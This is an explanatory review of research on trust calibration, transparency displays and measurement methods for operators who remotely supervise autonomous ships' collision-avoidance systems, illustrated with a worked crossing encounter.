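# Trust and transparency in the remote supervision of autonomous ships

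## What does a remote operator of an autonomous ship do, and what is calibrated trust?

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can, to some degree, operate without human action on board. An operator is still responsible for it, often from a remote operations centre, which is a control room ashore or on another ship. The operator follows the vessel through its sensors, can take control, and mainly has to judge when to let the ship's system act and when to step in. An operator who trusts the system too much will let it carry out a bad manoeuvre, and one who trusts it too little will override good manoeuvres or spend the watch redoing the system's work. Engineers and psychologists have written about trust in automation since the 1970s, but most maritime research on it is recent. *A systematic literature review of Human-Machine Cooperation in Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*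 (Xiang, Blanco-Davis and colleagues, 2025) included 81 publications from a search covering 2012 to early 2025, and hardly any of them date from before 2018.

### A crossing encounter

This example of a routine encounter uses invented figures. An uncrewed cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots in open water. Another ship, heading west at the same speed, comes into range on the cargo ship's starboard (right-hand) side, 3 nautical miles to the east and 3.4 to the north. The cargo ship's collision-avoidance software detects other vessels, estimates the risk of collision, and proposes or carries out a manoeuvre. Here it proposes a 40-degree turn to starboard. The proposal appears on a screen in the remote operations centre, and the operator must accept it or take over.

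The operator sees the scene through instruments, mainly the electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS), which shows the ship's position on an official chart and can overlay other traffic. Much of that traffic appears because it carries the automatic identification system (AIS), a transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, requires AIS on all passenger ships, on ships of at least 300 gross tonnage that sail internationally, and on cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage that do not. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) restates these rules. Many small boats don't carry AIS, so only radar, cameras or a lookout will find them. According to Xiang and colleagues, the ship sends its sensor data ashore, mostly by satellite on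 the open sea and also by radio or 5G near the coast. The centre then analyses the situation and sends commands back.

Two numbers on the display sum up the risk. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the point at which the two ships will be nearest if both hold to their predicted tracks, and navigators watch both its distance and the time left until the ships reach it. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** its relative velocity, then

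time to CPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

distance at CPA = |**r** + **v** × (time to CPA)|

Here **r** is (3.0, 3.4) nautical miles and **v** is (−12, −12) knots, so the ships will be closest in 16 minutes, at a distance of 0.28 miles, or a little over 500 metres. That is uncomfortably close for two large ships at sea. If the uncrewed ship turns 40 degrees to starboard at once, the distance grows to about 1.8 miles and it passes behind the other vessel. Both results hold only if the other ship keeps its course and speed.

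The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs) determine which ship should move. When two power-driven vessels meet head-on or nearly so, both must turn to starboard and pass port side to port side. A vessel in doubt about whether the meeting is head-on must assume that it is (Nautical Know How, *Rule 14*). In a crossing, the vessel that has the other to starboard must give way (Rule 15, reprinted in Maritime SA's *RULE 11*). This give-way vessel must act early and substantially, and must avoid crossing ahead of the other if circumstances allow. The other, called the stand-on vessel, must at first keep its course and speed. It may act once the give-way vessel is plainly failing to, and it must act when the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone.

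The uncrewed ship therefore gives way, and the proposed turn follows standard practice. It is early, large enough for the other ship's crew to notice, and takes the uncrewed ship behind the other vessel. An experienced navigator would probably accept it. But there may be a shoal to the east, or a fishing boat without a transponder on the new heading, and the operator has to decide whether the system has accounted for it. Checking delays the turn. If the operator deliberates for ten minutes and then accepts the same turn, the ships pass about 0.85 miles apart instead of 1.8.

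The IMO's new code for autonomous ships lists similar tasks. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026) reports that crew, aboard or remote, should be able to interpret the system's outputs, supervise it, verify decisions it initiates, and override it if necessary. All of these tasks require situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts the 1988 definition by the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. In the crossing, the operator perceives a contact to starboard, understands that their own ship must give way, and foresees that the ships will pass 500 metres apart if neither turns.

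### Degrees of autonomy, and what is at sea in 2026

The IMO sorts autonomous ships into four degrees, listed in *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024). At degree one, seafarers on board run the ship with some automated functions and decision support. At degree two, people control the ship from another location with seafarers still aboard, and at degree three they do so with nobody aboard. At degree four, the ship's operating system decides what to do by itself. The scale is only a rough guide to the operator's work because it combines where people are with who makes the decisions. The ship in the crossing encounter has no crew, like a ship of degree three, but the system works out the manoeuvre and the operator only approves it. Song and colleagues add that the degree can change during a voyage, since a ship might cross the open sea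 with little human intervention but need close supervision on the approach to port.

Xiang and colleagues report that ships of degree one are in ordinary service, while most current research and industrial development concerns degrees two and three. The IMO noted in *New international framework will regulate ships* (May 2026) that fully crewless or remotely operated ships remain few, though trials are increasing. The commercial market is in smaller craft. In *Autonomy Offshore*, Reiner (2026) describes uncrewed vessels that already survey seabeds and monitor offshore wind farms, and treats the crewless ocean-going cargo ship as a longer-term prospect.

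Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, uses several uncrewed vessels at once for coastal surveillance in the Middle East, according to its executive Haagensen (2026) in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*. Haagensen says operators at a single control centre ashore monitor the vessels and intervene when required. MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026) reports that the OMS Group opened a centre there in September 2026 for its long-range survey vessels, with certified master mariners as pilots. Near-term plans for large ships are more modest. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a concept study for a very large ore carrier whose crew would leave the bridge empty only in low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage. The shipowner, Polaris Shipping, plans to derive human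 response times, among other quantities, from real operations.

In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026) sees the supervisory side of this work as lagging behind the engineering, and lists among the current gaps too little attention to how people will supervise autonomous systems and intervene in them. Kei is a vice president of ABS, a classification society (a body that sets and checks technical standards for ships).

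### What trust is

An operator cannot verify every detection and calculation behind a proposed turn. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as a substitute for such complete knowledge. The review, on which much of the later human-factors literature builds, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. An operator who has nothing at stake, or who knows exactly what the software will do, does not need trust.

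Lee and See define trust as an attitude, which falls between a belief and an intention. The most widely used definition of trust between people, by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, treats it as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Song and colleagues define trust in autonomous ships as a belief in the system's capability. People's beliefs about a system shape their attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances permit. Reliance and compliance, which means accepting a particular recommendation, are both behaviours, and factors other than trust can affect them. An operator with a second ship in difficulty may accept a recommended turn because there is no time to examine it. Another may trust the system fully and still take the helm because they are confident in their own seamanship. An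 experimenter who counts accepted manoeuvres has therefore measured compliance, and needs further evidence to show that the operators trusted the system.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capability and distrust when it falls short. Trust can match a system's average performance and still be wrong in particular situations. Suppose a collision-avoidance system handles 98 of 100 crossings correctly in open water and 80 of 100 among fishing boats, and nine encounters in ten happen in open water. Its overall success rate is about 96 per cent. An operator who expects 96 per cent everywhere will trust the system far too much among the fishing boats, where it fails one time in five. Lee and See use three terms to describe how closely trust follows such differences. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust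 distinguishes between levels of capability. *Functional specificity* is whether trust attaches to particular functions, so that an operator might trust the system's tracking of large ships and doubt its detection of small ones. *Temporal specificity* is whether trust changes from moment to moment as the situation affects the system's capability. The operator in the example has good average calibration but poor resolution and low temporal specificity.

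Poorly calibrated trust can lead an operator to accept wrong output (over-reliance) or reject right output (under-reliance). Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse for much the same errors. Their maritime example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. For disuse, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. On a ship, needless overrides also reduce safety, because a late or hesitant manoeuvre by the give-way vessel leaves whoever controls the stand-on vessel unsure what the other ship will do.

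Lee and See report a study in which trusting people were better at noticing automation failures. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, and low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate further, that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust. They also cite a finding that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. This is a reason to be careful with maritime experiments that use students in place of navigators.

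### Showing more, or behaving better

Lee and See trace trust to three kinds of information about the automation. *Performance* is what it does and has done, including its reliability. *Process* is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it. People also infer one from another. An operator who has seen a long run of good manoeuvres may infer that the algorithms are sound, and one who understands the algorithms may infer how the next manoeuvre will go. Trust tends to be robust when it rests on several of these kinds of information, but it can be fragile when it rests on only one.

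A designer can give the operator two kinds of information about process. Transparency means showing what the system perceives, how it is reasoning and what it will do next. For the crossing, this means drawing the tracked contact, the predicted CPA and the planned route on the chart. An explanation, or decision rationale, says why the system chose this manoeuvre, for instance why it prefers a turn to slowing down. Endsley (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, separates the two by time and use. Transparency concerns the present and near future and supports situation awareness. Explanation is mainly retrospective and builds the mental model, the person's working idea of how the system behaves in general. The National Academies report makes the same distinction. It predicts that in fast, time-constrained operations people would decide mainly from the real-time display, while explanations would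 help later by improving their mental models. Where there is time to read an explanation before acting, both could affect the decision. Ship encounters fall between these cases. Sixteen minutes is long enough to read a sentence about why the system prefers a turn, but reading several would delay the operator's response and reduce the passing distance.

Two properties of a system's behaviour, reliability and predictability, are easy to confuse. Reliability is how often the system performs its task correctly under stated conditions, and predictability is how well the operator can foresee what it will do. A system that detects other vessels by AIS alone might hold its course whenever a small boat without a transponder crosses from starboard, when it should give way. An operator who knows of this defect can predict the error every time. Another system might reliably clear every vessel by more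 than a mile but be hard to predict, because it sometimes makes a small early turn, sometimes makes a large one and sometimes slows down. The first system may even be easier to supervise, since its operator knows when to take over, but it would be less safe if the operator's attention lapsed.

Predictability, too, can come from either the ship's behaviour or the operator's display. An operator can foresee the next manoeuvre because the chart shows the planned track or because the ship always gives way in the same manner. Lee and See list predictability with reliability under performance, but the National Academies report adopts a definition of transparency as the system's "understandability and predictability".

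Designers of these systems must therefore decide whether to show the operator more or make the ship behave more dependably. The two aims can compete for money, testing time and the operator's attention, and a persuasive display might raise trust in a system that has not improved. The two aims can also depend on each other. Dependable behaviour gives an operator good reason to trust the system in general, but if the system does not show when it has missed a fishing boat, the operator has little reason to trust it less in that encounter, as they should.

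## How can we tell whether an operator's trust is calibrated?

Trust is an attitude, so experimenters have to infer it from what operators report or do. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the existing measures into self-report, behaviour and physiological signals such as brain activity. Most of the maritime evidence comes from questionnaires and behaviour. Neither can show whether trust is calibrated unless the experimenter also knows how well the system performs, overall and in each kind of encounter.

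### Trust questionnaires

The most cited trust questionnaire is the Jian scale, which dates from a US Air Force report, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). People rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust or familiarity, such as "The system is dependable".

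To build the scale, Jian and colleagues had 120 students rate how closely 96 words related to trust or distrust. Words that scored high for trust scored low for distrust, with correlations of about −0.95, so the scale treats the two as opposite ends of one dimension. Other participants rated how similar pairs of words were, and the researchers turned the resulting clusters into statements. No participant used an automated system, and the researchers wrote that the scale still needed validation in experiments where a system's quality changes. Some items also fit a ship's software badly, such as "The system behaves in an underhanded manner", which comes from a cluster containing the words "sneaky" and "steal".

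Körber's scale, from 2019, has 19 statements, which HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists in full. They cover six dimensions:

- reliability and competence
- understanding and predictability
- the intentions of the developers
- familiarity with similar systems
- a general propensity to trust automation
- trust in the system itself

The first three correspond roughly to Lee and See's performance, process and purpose. Reviewers for the database judged that Körber's final items do not capture trust as Körber defines it. They also found it unclear whether anyone tested the Jian scale's finished statements, or only the words they were based on.

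The average score on Körber's second dimension doesn't separate the effect of transparency from that of dependable behaviour, because it combines "I was able to understand why things happened" with "The system reacts unpredictably". A better explanation could improve the score on the first item and a more consistent ship could improve the score on the second, but either would raise the average. Researchers who want to distinguish the two effects have to report the items individually.

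A score on either scale also can't be compared directly with the system's performance. The questionnaires don't establish whether 5 out of 7 is the right amount of trust in a system that handles 85 per cent of encounters correctly. An experimenter can still check whether ratings follow reliability, for instance by having the same operators rate the system in open water and again among fishing boats. An experimenter can also ask operators how many of the next 100 encounters they expect the system to handle correctly, and compare their answers with the true rate. However, this measures a belief about the system, which is only one of the things that shape trust.

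### Behaviour, awareness and workload

The simplest behavioural measure is the compliance rate, the share of recommendations that an operator accepts. It does not measure reliance when the system recommends nothing, such as when the software misses a fishing boat and the operator does not intervene. How often operators take over and how closely they monitor the system are better measures of this kind of reliance. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, treats reliance in a similar way, with drivers who trust the automation likely to leave it on and watch the driving task less.

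A count of take-overs means little unless the experimenter also checks what the ship was about to do, because taking over is good supervision before a bad manoeuvre but under-reliance before a good one. Response time is ambiguous too. An operator may accept a turn quickly because they trust the system, because the encounter is easy or because there is no time to think.

Experimenters usually measure monitoring with eye tracking, which records how often and how long the operator looks at the automation or the raw data behind it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. People who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. But that average comes from just two studies, one of 35 people and one of six, and it leaves out a study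 in which participants had to click to see more information.

An operator can correctly accept a turn without knowing where the other ship is, so experimenters often measure situation awareness as well. The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions about the scene. In a crossing, the experimenter might ask where the nearest contact is, which ship must give way, and how close the ships will pass if neither turns. The experimenter scores the answers against the simulator's record. The method is much harder to use on a real watch, where the experimenter cannot pause the traffic.

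Workload matters because a busy operator may accept a recommendation without trusting it. The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers average the six ratings, sometimes after weighting them by how much each one mattered to the person. The scores usually describe a whole session or block of trials, so a few very demanding minutes may not show up in them.

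### Why compliance can match reliability without calibration

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 85 of them are right. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each encounter allows only two manoeuvres, one right and one wrong. An operator who rejects a recommendation therefore carries out the other manoeuvre, which is right only if the recommendation was wrong.

If a system makes 100 recommendations and 85 are right, Operator A might accept 85 at random while Operator B accepts the 85 right ones. Both have a compliance rate of 85 per cent, the same as the system's reliability. On average, though, A accepts only 72.25 of the right recommendations (0.85 × 85) and also accepts 12.75 of the wrong ones (0.85 × 15). The last column adds an operator who accepts everything.

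| | Operator A | Operator B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (hits) | 72.25 | 85 | 85 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 12.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 12.75 | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (correct rejections) | 2.25 | 15 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 74.5% | 100% | 85% |

Operator A matches the system's reliability and still does worse than someone who never questions it. Psychologists call this pattern probability matching.

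Real results can look well calibrated for the same reason. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for a series of missions, with advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. When the display showed more of the system's reasoning, the students accepted about 91 per cent of the right advice and 27 per cent of the wrong advice. From those figures, they followed 75 per cent of the advice overall, which matches the system's reliability even though they accepted some of the wrong advice. They were still far better than Operator A at telling good advice from bad.

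Signal detection theory separates how well people distinguish two kinds of event from their general tendency to respond one way. For recommendations, the two rates it needs are

hit rate *H* = right recommendations accepted / all right recommendations

false-alarm rate *F* = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations

and the two measures are

sensitivity *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

bias *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

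The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.85) is about 1.04. Sensitivity is zero when an operator accepts right and wrong recommendations equally often, and it grows as the difference between the two rates increases. In the *Beyond AI advice* (2026) model of how people take advice from AI, a negative *c* means a general tendency to accept advice and a positive *c* means a tendency to reject it.

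Operator A has a *d′* of 0 and a *c* of −1.04. Operator B's rates are 1 and 0, for which z is infinite, so researchers adjust such rates slightly. Tatasciore and colleagues replace 0 with 0.5/*n* and 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of recommendations the rate is based on. This gives Operator B a *d′* of about 4.4. It also gives the operator who accepts everything a *d′* of about 0.7, even though that operator does not distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones. This happens because there are many more right recommendations than wrong ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, recommends estimating sensitivity across several tests because a single test contains few errors.

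The best bias depends on what the mistakes cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. In the example, an operator who wants the lowest expected cost should accept a recommendation when

P(evidence if it is right) / P(evidence if it is wrong) > (15/85) × (cost of accepting a wrong one / cost of rejecting a right one)

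If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is about 0.18, so the operator should accept unless what they see is at least 5.7 times as likely with a wrong recommendation as with a right one. If accepting a wrong manoeuvre is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the threshold rises to about 1.8, and the operator needs some evidence that the recommendation is right. A well-calibrated operator might therefore accept far fewer than 85 recommendations in dangerous waters.

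Sensitivity still measures decisions rather than trust. A skilled navigator who works out every encounter alone could reach a high *d′* while ignoring the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) raises a similar objection to measuring reliance by agreement with an AI system, since agreement does not show how the advice influenced the person. One remedy is to record the person's decision both before and after the advice appears. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* reports an experiment of this kind, in which the automation became more reliable for one group and less reliable for another. Participants' use of the advice changed with its reliability, but their trust ratings did not. The researchers suspect that deciding first may have altered how participants saw the advice, so the remedy may affect trust.

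### How weakly ratings track behaviour

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews experiments that measured both trust ratings and dependence, meaning how far people used the automation or acted on its advice. The average correlation across people was low, so those who reported more trust did not necessarily depend on the automation more. A similar review of 14 articles in Patton's 2023 dissertation found an average correlation of 0.15, which means that differences in trust accounted for about 2 per cent of the differences in dependence. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from an experiment with six people.

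Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability increased both trust ratings and dependence, but increased the ratings twice as fast. Trust and behaviour can therefore move in the same direction when the system changes, even though trust poorly predicts which people will use the system most.

The low correlation across people may be due to imprecise trust ratings and differences in how people use the points on a scale. Another possible reason is that operators compare the system with themselves. In Patton's own experiments, which included a task of detecting hostile ships, people used the automation more when their trust was high relative to their confidence in their own ability. The correlation can also be higher in particular tasks, and was between 0.45 and 0.67 in the collision-avoidance experiments with students in *Transparent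 systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025).

A study that measures only trust ratings should limit its conclusions to operators' opinions. If a new display raises average trust from 4 to 5 out of 7, operators may accept only slightly more recommendations, or no more at all. The ratings also do not show whether any additional manoeuvres operators accept would be right or wrong.

*Decision-Making While Interacting With Unmanned Vessels* (Conceição, Sousa and colleagues, 2023) found such a gap between opinion and behaviour. The study gave questions based on Körber's six dimensions to 110 people, mostly Portuguese naval cadets and officers, and averaged the dimensions into one index of confidence in autonomous ships. The average was mildly positive, at 3.2 out of 5. The study found no evidence that people with high and low scores manoeuvred differently. In a simulator version,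 33 participants tended to pass closer to crewed ships than to autonomous ones, despite the favourable ratings. However, these participants were navigators meeting autonomous ships, not operators supervising them, and most of the differences in manoeuvring were not statistically significant. The index may also partly explain the mismatch, because it includes familiarity, which was only weakly related to the other five dimensions.

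### Limits of the maritime experiments

Small experiments can easily miss a real link between trust and behaviour. With 20 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. An experiment would need roughly 350 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.15. Few maritime experiments come near that number, so finding no link is weak evidence that none exists.

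The 128 participants in the two experiments by Pharmer and colleagues were psychology undergraduates, who lack the knowledge a ship's officer would use to check a recommendation. They took part online, on their own computers, in sessions of about 45 minutes, and each trial contained one other ship to avoid. An officer might catch errors that these students missed, or might reject good advice because of greater confidence in their own judgement. The results therefore do not show in which direction officers would differ from students.

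Short sessions are a separate problem. According to Kohn and colleagues, people start with a general propensity to trust, which matters less as they gain experience with a particular system. Trust ratings taken after 45 minutes may still reflect much of that propensity, whereas a remote operator might supervise the same system for years.

The number of system errors in an experiment matters as much as the number of participants. If the system never errs, the experimenter cannot calculate sensitivity or a false-alarm rate (the share of wrong recommendations accepted), so high compliance might come from good judgement or from accepting everything. A few errors allow only a coarse measurement. In the first experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, 4 of the 32 recommended turns were wrong, so each participant's false-alarm rate could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. As a group, the students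 accepted 72 per cent of the right turns and 68 per cent of the wrong ones, which suggests that they barely distinguished them.

Adding errors to the system improves the measurements but makes the task less realistic. If a system were right 99 per cent of the time, about two-thirds of 40-encounter sessions would contain no error. Experimenters therefore use systems that fail much more often than a shipowner would accept, and participants may learn to expect failures. Testing at sea would not easily solve this problem. Poornikoo (2024) notes in *Modeling Perspective on Human-Automation Interaction (HAI)* that safety, cost and practicality make human-automation interactions difficult or impossible to study in real settings, and proposes simulation models as an alternative.

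Many experimenters also ask about trust only once, at the end, as Pharmer and colleagues did. A single rating cannot show whether trust fell after an error, recovered later or differed between open water and heavy traffic. Tatasciore and colleagues collected ratings after each block of 100 missions, so they could compare two displays but not individual decisions. An experimenter could pause the simulation to ask more often, but this would interrupt the watch and draw the operator's attention to trust.

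## Does showing what the system perceives, reasons and plans improve understanding?

A transparent display can help operators calibrate their trust only if they understand what it shows. Maritime researchers have therefore focused on whether navigators who see more of a system's workings better understand what it will do and why. Designers first have to choose what to show, because a collision-avoidance system processes far more information than anyone can read in the minutes before a turn. Researchers have mainly used two models to sort this information.

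### Three levels of transparency

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and other researchers first published in 2014 through the US Army Research Laboratory. In this literature, an agent is a robot or piece of software that pursues goals with some independence. The SAT model divides the information an agent can display into three levels, which parallel Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

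- Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and plans. In the crossing encounter, the display would show the uncrewed ship's position, course and speed, and the proposed 40-degree turn to starboard.
- Level 2 is the agent's reasoning, including the constraints on its plan. The display would show that the other ship is crossing from starboard, so the uncrewed ship must give way, and that a shoal to the east limits how far it can turn.
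- Level 3 is the predicted outcome, with the chance of failure and any uncertainty in the prediction. The display would show that the ships should pass 1.8 miles apart if the other ship keeps its course and speed.

Each of Endsley's levels depends on the one before it, since an operator cannot comprehend a contact they have not perceived. But the SAT levels are independent, so a designer could show the predicted passing distance without the reasoning.

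In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Each participant used four displays. The simplest gave only level 1 information, and the others successively added the main reason for the robot's actions, its predictions, and the uncertainty in its information. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and foresaw its actions better when the display included predictions than when it stopped at the reasons. Showing the uncertainty brought no further gain, and workload did not differ between displays. The improvement in comprehension was modest, with the choice of display accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Participants had no need to correct the robot, so the experiment could not test whether predictions would have helped them intervene at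 better moments.

### From processing stages to the chart

In 2000, the human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a model with four stages of information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. They meant it to help designers decide which stages to automate, and how far. Van de Merwe (2023), in *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, uses the same stages to decide which information a supervisor should see. Their names differ slightly to suit the steps of collision avoidance.

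The model organises the information but does not specify which facts a navigator needs. The doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* describes how van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators and studied the COLREGs to identify these facts. The method, goal-directed task analysis, starts from a navigator's goals, works out the decisions each goal requires, and lists the information needed for each decision.

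van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, turned the resulting list into a radar display. Their illustration is a head-on meeting in which the ship plans a 12-degree turn to starboard. The table applies their design to the crossing encounter.

| Stage in the 2000 model | Stage in collision avoidance | What the operator would see in the crossing encounter |
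|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Condition detection | A marker and a ship type for every detected object, and the status of the sensors |
| Information analysis | Condition analysis | The westbound ship in red, with labels for a crossing and a motor vessel, and the directions in which the uncrewed ship has room to manoeuvre |
| Decision selection | Action planning | "GW" for give way, the planned track, and the next course and speed |
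| Action implementation | Action control | The uncrewed ship's actual heading and speed as it turns |

A system works through these stages in order, but van de Merwe and colleagues show them to the operator in nearly the reverse order. They argue that a supervisor needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision before learning how it reached its decision. Their simplest display therefore shows the decision and the planned actions, with the ship's track drawn for the next three six-minute steps. In the crossing, the ships would be closest about 11 and a half minutes after the turn, so an 18-minute track would extend well beyond that point.

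A fuller display adds the system's analysis. Red marks the vessel on a collision course, and orange marks any other vessel that matters during the manoeuvre, such as one near the new heading. An indicator around the uncrewed ship shows where it can go within the next six minutes, and tables beside the radar picture list the factors behind its choice of safe speed. The fullest display adds the detection stage, circling in green every object the system has found. Van de Merwe and colleagues expected that showing everything at once would probably overload the supervisor, while isolated pieces might not convey the system's reasoning.

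Two licensed navigators, with 5 and 19 years' experience, tried the design. They talked through five traffic situations, describing how they thought the system would resolve each one rather than how they would do it themselves. Their comments shaped the final version. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, have since extended the action-planning stage with contrastive explanations, which compare the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative.

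### What a suggested route leaves unclear

In *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023) tested a display that showed much less. Their electronic chart showed other vessels' AIS symbols and a suggested route as a dotted red line, but no reasons for the route. Seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years' experience at sea, acted as operators in a remote operations centre. They were responsible for eight ships and did not know the details of any ship's situation. When the system asked for help, the student went to a simulated bridge and had at least 60 seconds before the ship needed to manoeuvre. The ship followed the suggested route unless the student intervened.

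The students did not know that the system was a mock-up. An experienced navigator had chosen the routes in advance. Each student completed eight encounters based on real traffic around a ferry crossing in a Norwegian fjord. In four of them, the suggested route would not have caused a collision, but a better one was available. Afterwards the students marked their answers on scales that the researchers converted to 0–100.

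| Question | Mean | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the system | 60 | 20–88 |
| Reliability | 61 | 19–98 |
| Trustworthiness | 58 | 32–71 |
| Comfort in relying on it for critical decisions | 44 | 16–75 |
| Ease of understanding how it reached its suggestion | 59 | 21–78 |
| Understanding of how it builds its picture of the situation | 40 | 11–69 |
| Importance of understanding its reasoning | 87 | 65–100 |

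The averages are rough because each row comes from one question answered by seven people. The individual answers still show that a student could rate the system highly without knowing how it worked. The student who gave the highest mark for reliability (98) also gave the lowest mark (11) for understanding how the system builds its picture of the situation.

In interviews, the students said they could often work out the reason for a route from the traffic and the COLREGs. Five of them found this much harder when the system had to take more than one ship into account. They usually gave the example of two ships approaching from starboard, where the dotted line seemed to turn to port and cross ahead of both. In fact, a ship following the line would have passed behind the first vessel before turning to port to leave more room for the second. An operator also needs to know where the other vessels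 will be as the ship follows its route, which a line on a chart doesn't show.

All seven students asked for a trial function that would run the encounter forward and show the outcome. Four wanted to know which COLREG the system was applying and why it had chosen the manoeuvre. Three wanted it to mark the vessels it had taken into account, and two wanted several manoeuvres in order of priority. These requests cover much the same information as the upper SAT levels. However, Madsen and colleagues tested only one display, so the study does not show whether adding this information would have improved the students' decisions.

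### What more information added

van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, compared four levels of transparency in an experiment with 34 navigators. The navigators interpreted information from an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system in 16 traffic situations, at two levels of complexity. The transparency levels differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

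To prepare for the experiment, a navigator built 70 situations in a desktop simulator, covering crossings, head-on meetings, overtaking and traffic with no risk of collision. A situation counted as simple if the ship was free to turn either way, and complex if obstacles such as a buoy or another vessel ruled out some manoeuvres. Two other navigators spent a day and a half checking whether the situations were realistic and whether each required the ship to give way or stand on.

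Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload, but they took longer to comprehend the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning. Complex traffic reduced situation awareness, increased workload and lengthened comprehension time at every level of transparency, except that more transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on level 2 situation awareness (comprehension). The navigators could still understand the system's reasoning when obstacles restricted its choices.

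That exception matters because an experienced navigator can often guess the reason for a simple turn, as Madsen's students did, and needs help more in complicated traffic. But in the situations that van de Merwe and colleagues prepared, the ship was never in conflict with more than one vessel at a time. The experiment therefore supports showing the system's reasoning when there is little room to manoeuvre, but gives less direct evidence about encounters like the one that confused the students.

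Slower comprehension matters more when less time is available. In the crossing encounter, each minute of delay before the turn reduces the passing distance by about 180 metres, so an operator who spends ten more seconds on the display loses about 30 metres out of more than 3 kilometres. For an operator with only 60 seconds to act, those ten seconds would be a sixth of the available time. van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution in time-critical applications. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) surveyed 100 studies on autonomous ships in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* and found that unsafe actions by operators are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when there may be little time to read. They propose a display that adjusts what it explains and when, based on an estimate of the operator's mental state.

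A later simulator study gave a more mixed result. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) designed several transparency layers made up of labels, diagrams and simulations. They tested these with nautical students and licensed navigators, using SAGAT questions to measure situation awareness. Participants preferred the layers that supported level 3 situation awareness, or foresight. This preference fits the earlier students' request for a trial function and the robot experiment, where predictions improved understanding.

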